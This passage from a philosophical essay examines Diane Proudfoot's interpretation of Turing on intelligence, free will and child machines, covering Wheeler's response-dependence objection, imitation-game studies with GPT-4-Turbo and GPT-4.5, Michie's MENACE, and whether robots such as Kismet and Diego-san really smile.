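Copeland, who wrote with Proudfoot on the unorganised machines, reads Turing's remarks on free will differently. According to Proudfoot, Copeland takes Turing to have thought that a determined machine could convincingly imitate a partly random brain. The machine's appearance of free will would be "mere sham", but calling it a brain would still be "not altogether unreasonable". Proudfoot objects that Turing was willing to say that a machine had really originated something. She adds that if free will is response-dependent, a machine's apparent freedom is no more a sham than the redness of an object whose particles have no colour.

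Turing's 1951 broadcast is a problem for both Copeland and Proudfoot. Turing said that there were "two ways out" of the problem of free will. Either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we do have free will but nobody can tell this from our behaviour. He called a machine's imitation of free will a sham only on the second supposition, and said he did not know how to decide between the two. Copeland's version leaves out this condition. Proudfoot's response-dependent free will would be a third way out, and Turing did not mention a third. The texts support Proudfoot much better on originality than on free will, and Turing needed only originality to answer Lovelace.

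In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, accepts that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but distinguishes two models of response-dependence. On the transparency model, having a property, such as being red, is just producing the right reaction in us. On the reference-fixing model, our reactions pick out a property only provisionally, and its underlying nature determines which things have it. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but a liquid that seemed like water would not be water unless it was H₂O. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model, while Turing's remarks fit the reference-fixing model. If he is right, her conclusion about computation fails, because the underlying nature of intelligence could be a kind of computation.

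Wheeler prefers the reference-fixing model for two main reasons. First, it gives a better account of the expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent. On the transparency model, such an expert is wrong simply for disagreeing with novices, whereas on the reference-fixing model the expert can be wrong about what intelligence is. Second, the transparency model may be circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of interrogators' judgments, which themselves require intelligence. A similar account of colour avoids this circularity, because one can describe a sensation of red without first saying what makes an object red.

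Turing's treatment of initiative gives Wheeler some further support, because Turing first named the missing ingredient and then left its nature for researchers to discover, as in the water example. But the reference-fixing model would also let us withdraw a pass if the machine turned out to have the wrong insides, which fits badly with the imitation game. In the 1952 discussion, Newman said that, as he understood the test, one may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and according to Proudfoot, Turing agreed. Turing also said that once we can see cause and effect at work in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. This suggests that he didn't expect a look inside to reveal what thinking is.

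Proudfoot has apparently not yet answered Wheeler in print. In a note to her 2022 paper, she deferred her reply to a forthcoming paper, "Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style", which does not seem to have appeared. She had earlier called it anachronistic to ask whether Turing's account was about the concept of intelligence or the property. That does not answer the objection, because her own conclusion about computation depends on which of the two his account was about.

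### Language models in the imitation game

Proudfoot has helped to run the test. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) had 37 interrogators each question a person and OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit. All but one identified the machine. In 37 games between a man and a woman, only 16 interrogators identified the man. The model clearly failed, but OpenAI released it in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

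A later model, GPT-4.5, did much better. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona. These games also had a human contestant, and interrogators could ask anything but had only five minutes. Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman for comparison. When Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, the man fooled 57% of interrogators, which did not differ significantly from chance. GPT-4.5's rate was higher than both that figure and chance, which Temtsin and colleagues suggest could serve as the standard instead.

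The remaining objection is the time limit. Turing mentioned five minutes only in a prediction about progress by the end of the century, and *Who are you?* also says that the figure was not part of his criterion. Temtsin and colleagues think that such a short game discourages interrogators from probing further, and only 4 of their 74 games ended within five minutes. Longer games did not produce significantly more correct answers, but this does not show that a limit is harmless, because the interrogators could stop whenever they felt sure. Proudfoot's formula does not mention time, however, and GPT-4.5 has a good claim to meet it as it stands. She would have to accept that the model is intelligent or add a condition.

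In another test, from *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), language models imitate one another instead of human beings, so the test does not bear on her formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, became almost indistinguishable from Claude Opus 4.6 once it could question that model beforehand.

Proudfoot does not appear to have published anything linking language models to child machines. Her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test* (2024) mentions both but does not connect them, and the 2025 study treats GPT-4-Turbo only as a contestant. Her second formula would apply to a language model only if the model had a teacher it could surprise, and there is no such teacher when a program scores the answers during training.

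## Later learning machines and the robot that smiles

Within a year of Turing's 1950 paper, a learning program was running at Cambridge, and its author called it a child machine. Proudfoot traces a line from this program to the humanoid robots of the 1990s and later. The early connections are documented influences, but most of the later ones are resemblances. Some of the later robots have faces, and Proudfoot thinks at least one of them does not really smile.

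### Programs and matchboxes

Anthony Oettinger wrote the Cambridge program in 1951 for the EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers. It simulates a small child on a shopping trip. As it searches for items in a simulated world of shops, it learns what each shop stocks, so that later it can go directly to the right one. Oettinger published the work as *Programming a digital computer to learn* (1952). The program's education amounts to filling in a list that it then only consults, so it shows little of what Turing called initiative.

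Christopher Strachey had written a draughts program that was, apart from Turing's own chess program, the first to use heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb). He contributed no learning machine, but in 1951 he called Turing's comparison with teaching a child "absolutely fundamental". He said the first task was to get a machine to learn from a teacher, as a child does. He also counted learning from experience without a teacher among the most important features of thinking, and believed he had "the glimmerings of an idea" of how a machine might do it.

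Donald Michie, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, took up the proposal most fully. He recalled that he, Turing and Jack Good formed a discussion club there around Turing's "astonishing 'child machine' concept", and that he resolved to devote his life to machine intelligence. The phrase "child machine" dates from 1950, so Michie was probably describing the wartime talks in later words. If he remembered their subject correctly, Turing had the idea before his 1947 lecture.

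In the 1960s Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts-And-Crosses Engine, from about 300 matchboxes. Each box represented a position the machine could face, and the coloured beads inside stood for possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and played that move. After a win, the operator added beads of the colours drawn, and after a loss took the drawn beads away. MENACE has the same credit assignment problem as Turing's P-type, because every move in a lost game loses a bead, including the good ones. But unlike the P-type, which cannot change its permanent entries, MENACE can correct this in later games, because losing one bead only makes a move less likely.

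Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh went on to build the Freddy robots, which learned to handle objects and assemble differently shaped blocks into a toy. Michie later criticised attempts to build human-level expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge of one field, for neglecting the child machine.

### Michie's demand for rapport

In 2001 Michie said that AI was part of the way to a child machine, because programmers knew how to acquire knowledge and represent it in a program. They still had to build a "virtual person" that a user could interact with comfortably and that understood enough language to be "educable, both by example and by precept". He wanted the machine to be human-type as well as human-level, and he thought HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, was only human-level.

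Michie thought the teacher must also have a rapport with the machine, because without it there would be no "dependable channels of communication" and the education would probably fail. He compared a machine that lacked this rapport to a clever autistic child. The comparison is poor, and Proudfoot reports that autistic children seem to respond better to robot teachers than to human ones.

Turing had asked only for two-way communication. Michie's demand combines the teacher's ease with the machine's understanding, but a teacher may feel at ease with a machine that understands nothing. That ease can still help, since Zlotowski and colleagues note that a human-like appearance encourages people to interact with a machine and so gives it more training. But Michie distinguished "real" rapport from "illusory" rapport, and only a machine that understands its teacher can be taught by precept.

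### Robots that resemble the proposal

In the 1990s Rodney Brooks and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms, hands, cameras and microphones, and a "brain" outside its body. It looks much like the robot Turing described in 1948 and then abandoned. Many people helped to train Cog to reach for objects and play with toys, so its engineers often did not know quite what was going on inside it, as Turing had expected. Proudfoot writes that the project revived Turing's idea, but her evidence is this likeness and Brooks's remark that he dreamt of having a thinking robot, a dream he could have had without Turing's influence.

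A few later researchers appeal to Turing directly. Proudfoot cites two 2012 talks on the child machine by Raj Reddy, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

Researchers in developmental robotics want to build a machine that acquires the social abilities of a human infant, such as following another person's gaze or distinguishing its own beliefs from someone else's, in the way infants do. Diego-san, a robot toddler from Javier Movellan's laboratory at the University of California San Diego, is one of Proudfoot's main examples. Its makers suppose that humans are born with fragmented motor control, and that integrating it leads to social interaction and language. Proudfoot therefore counts Diego-san as an initially unorganised child machine. It learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth, which Movellan calls "the very beginning of gesturing".

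Turing would not have liked the robot's hyper-realistic face, which seems to have dimples. He hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, and he expected the results to have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

### The timing of Diego-san's smile

Diego-san's smile comes from a study of babies. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) analysed weekly sessions between 13 mothers and their infants, who were 4 to 17 weeks old. To infer each infant's goal from its behaviour, they modelled how the mother's smiling responded to the infant's. They considered four possible goals: both smiling, neither smiling, only the mother smiling, or only the infant smiling. For each goal, they calculated the timing of smiles that would produce the most time in that state, then compared it with the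 infant's actual timing. They analysed the mothers in the same way.

Shared smiling was the best match for 10 of the 13 mothers, and the mother smiling alone was the best match for 11 of the 13 infants. By chance, about three in each group would have had those matches.

An infant with this goal still has to smile now and then, because a mother who smiles alone soon stops. When an infant stopped smiling while the mother was still smiling, the infant was most likely to start again after about one second.

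The researchers then programmed the infants' timing into Diego-san, and 32 students each spent four periods of three minutes with it. The robot used a different strategy in each period:

- It followed the infants' timing.
- It copied the student's expression.
- It followed the infants' timing but was more likely to match the student.
- It replayed its smiles from the previous student's session, so that their timing had nothing to do with the student in front of it.

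The students smiled alone for significantly longer when the robot used the infants' timing than when it used any other strategy. In this sense Proudfoot is right that people reacted to the robot as mothers react to infants. But the students rated the robot more highly the more time they and the robot spent smiling together, so smiling alone was not what they enjoyed most.

Diego-san did not learn this timing. The experiment tests a theory about babies and provides little evidence about whether anyone could bring up a machine to smile. Another robot in Movellan's laboratory, a robotic head modelled on Einstein, is closer to Turing's proposal because it learned to form a smile from random movements of its artificial facial muscles.

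The study also does not show that infants mean to make their mothers smile. Ruvolo and colleagues use "goal" in the sense that a thermostat has one, and do not claim that infants are aware of having one. Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026), in *Smiling in time*, filmed 58 infants with their mothers, fathers and a stranger at 4 and 8 months. Infants ended shared smiles at about eight times the rate that adults did. This could mean that infants prefer the adult to smile alone, or that they find shared smiling very exciting and stop to calm down.

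### Why Kismet does not smile

In the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a robot head with caricatured childlike features, a babbling voice, and internal "drives" and "emotions" that control its expressions. She designed it to make people respond as they would to a baby, and they did. When one man put his face very close to Kismet, it drew back with a look and sound of annoyance. He rolled his chair back about three feet and apologised.

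Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, observes that Breazeal usually puts quotation marks around the robot's "emotions" but not around "smile" or "frown". Proudfoot thinks "smile" needs them too. Drawing on the later writings of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, she distinguishes anatomical smiling, making the shape of a smile, from embedded smiling, a meaningful act. An emoticon smiles anatomically, and so does a patient whose orthodontist says "smile into the mirror". People can also speak in a smiling tone of voice, which shows that the word can mean more than a shape.

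Embedded smiling requires varied, changing facial expressions. Wittgenstein imagined a face that had only five positions and snapped from one to the next, and he doubted that its smile would really be a smile. Kismet's face moves smoothly between expressions, but Proudfoot judges that it lacks the normal human range and that its expressions are too regular. She allows, for the sake of argument, that better engineering could solve this.

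It would not solve the problem of context, because a smile must also be part of a wider pattern of life. A picture of a smiling face looks kind if we imagine the person watching a child at play, and malicious if we imagine the person watching an enemy suffer. We can therefore ask what sort of smile it is. Kismet's smile is not friendly, kind or malicious, because the robot does none of the other things that friendly, kind or malicious people do.

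Proudfoot concludes that Kismet is only a "smiling-machine". She takes the idea from Wittgenstein's remarks on the pianola, which "reads" the holes in a paper roll without understanding them. She thinks Kismet cannot see a smile as a smile, because that requires a general acquaintance with human behaviour. If she is right, people's rapport with Kismet is illusory in Michie's sense.

None of this depends on whether Kismet feels anything. In 2013 Proudfoot says that a feeling of happiness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a smile, and points out that an insincere smile means the same as a sincere one. She is less careful in her 2014 paper, where she writes that saying a robot smiles implies that it has the relevant human emotion. Insincere smiles disprove this. Zlotowski and colleagues write more cautiously that saying a robot smiles implies an intent to communicate and an inner state,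 "typically happiness". The 2013 argument is the best of the three because it doesn't require first settling whether machines can have feelings.

### The newborn's smile

A newborn cannot be friendly, kind or malicious either, so by the same standard it does not smile. Proudfoot raises this objection herself. Wittgenstein mocked the idea of a newborn with an adult's facial expressions, and denied that a newborn could be friendly or thankful. However, psychologists usually say that social smiling begins at about two months, when an infant still has very little of the life that Wittgenstein's standard seems to require. If these infants do not count as smiling under that standard, it may be too strict for robots as well.

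Proudfoot replies that an infant is much closer to a smiling adult than Kismet is. The infant's expressions are more varied and irregular, and occur in many more contexts. She adds that Wittgenstein allowed for primitive expression, and was willing to say that a child who stares at something, reaches for it and perhaps cries out is expressing a desire. An infant's smile could similarly be a primitive expression of pleasure.

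Variability and the number of contexts are matters of degree. Wittgenstein's example of primitive expression, reaching for an object, does not exclude robots, even though primitive expression sounds like a difference in kind. Diego-san also reaches for objects. If reaching helps to express a child's desire, Proudfoot must explain why it does not do so for the robot, and her reasons are again greater variety and more contexts.

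The 2026 study gives Proudfoot stronger support. Strangers started smiling sooner than mothers and smiled for longer, yet infants returned strangers' smiles at only about three quarters of the rate for their mothers' smiles. Salvadori and colleagues attribute this to the history that infants share with their mothers. Diego-san's timing depended on who was smiling and when, but not on whom it was facing. This difference is real, but it concerns infants of four months and older, and a designer could give a robot a memory of the people it had met.

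The newborn stands apart most clearly because carers treat its smiles as meaningful before they are, and the baby learns from this what a smile does. Breazeal hoped that Kismet would learn from people in the same way. A machine that did so would be in the infant's position, whatever it was made of. Proudfoot's standard does not rule this out, and in 2017 she wrote that there is no reason to believe a machine could never smile.

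Her 2013 paper also concludes that it is misleading to call robots such as Kismet child machines, because they differ so much from "a paradigm smiling human". But a paradigm smiling human is an adult, and a child machine should be compared with a child. Turing's term also did not imply a smile, since the machines he tried to teach had no faces. The name would mislead if the machine could not be educated, as a pianola cannot. *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025) notes that a pianola cannot delete or change the holes in its roll, whereas Turing wanted a machine that altered its own instructions. By 2017 Proudfoot was calling the robot Diego-san a child machine. The name fits its reaching, which it learned, but not the timing of its smile.

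### Two standards

Proudfoot says that Kismet's display is not smiling "even if we react to the robot by smiling". Yet ordinary people treat Kismet as if it were alive, mirror its behaviour and apologise to it. If smiling were response-dependent, as she takes Turing to have thought intelligence is, Kismet would seem to smile.

She can answer that reactions count only in the right conditions, but those conditions are hard to find for a face. Zlotowski and colleagues considered an imitation game in which the interrogator sees both the robot and the human, and objected that interrogators might judge the skin or the facial muscles, which are irrelevant to intelligence and emotion. If both contestants are hidden, the robot's face plays no part. The paper calls for a test of expressiveness that resists anthropomorphism, but does not supply one.

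Wittgenstein's remarks suggest a way to reconcile the two standards. He doubted the five-position smile partly because "I might not be able to react as I do to a smile", so the observer's reaction matters to him too. The right conditions for judging a smile might then be long acquaintance in many situations, instead of a few minutes in a laboratory. Kismet would probably fail this test, because people would get used to its small repertoire. Proudfoot does not propose the test, but it would let her keep both standards. Variety and context would explain why people go on responding to real smiles.

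The standards still conflict over a machine that talks well but has no life among people. If it passes the imitation game, it is intelligent by the criterion Proudfoot finds in Turing. But Wittgenstein described hope and belief, too, as "embedded in human life", and it is hard to see why thinking should be an exception. *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* rejects the common view that Wittgenstein opposed Turing and was hostile to AI, but even if the paper is right, the question of whether this machine thinks remains open.

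Turing seems to have regarded a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream as irrelevant to whether it could think. Proudfoot could follow him and say that smiling requires a life while thinking requires only conversation, but she would then have to explain why the two concepts differ.

### The verdict of 2017

Proudfoot wrote in 2017 that developmental robotics "has a long way to go" before it produces a child machine with infant-level social intelligence. Much of her evidence was already old, and Kismet had retired. Since then machines have become far better at language, as GPT-4.5's success in five-minute imitation games shows. Anyone can now give a language model instructions in ordinary English or show it a few examples, which is much of what Michie wanted in 2001. (What a user says in one conversation usually leaves the trained network unchanged, however, so the lesson may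 not last.)

This progress is more relevant to Proudfoot's requirement of context than to her requirement of a mobile face. A robot that spoke through a language model could welcome, console or tease someone while it smiled, and we could then begin to say what kind of smile it was.

Infants cannot talk, though, so infant-level social intelligence is a different target. The 2026 study gives some idea of what that intelligence involves. Four-month-olds began to smile at almost three times the rate when an adult was already smiling than otherwise. When nobody was smiling, eight-month-olds began to smile at about one and a half times the rate of four-month-olds. A robot that developed this pattern by interacting with people would be strong evidence against Proudfoot's verdict. Diego-san reproduced the timing of infants' smiles only because its programmers had built that timing in.
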